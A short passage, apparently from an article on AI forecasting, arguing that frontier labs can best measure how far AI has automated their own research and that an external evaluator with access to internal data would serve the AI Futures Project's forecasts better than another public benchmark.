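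But they think frontier laboratories are best placed to track how far AI has automated their own research, and that outsiders' inferences from indirect signals would be far less reliable. The AI Futures Project's shortest forecasts depend heavily on that measurement, so an evaluator who can inspect a company's internal data and publish the findings would be more useful for them than another public benchmark.
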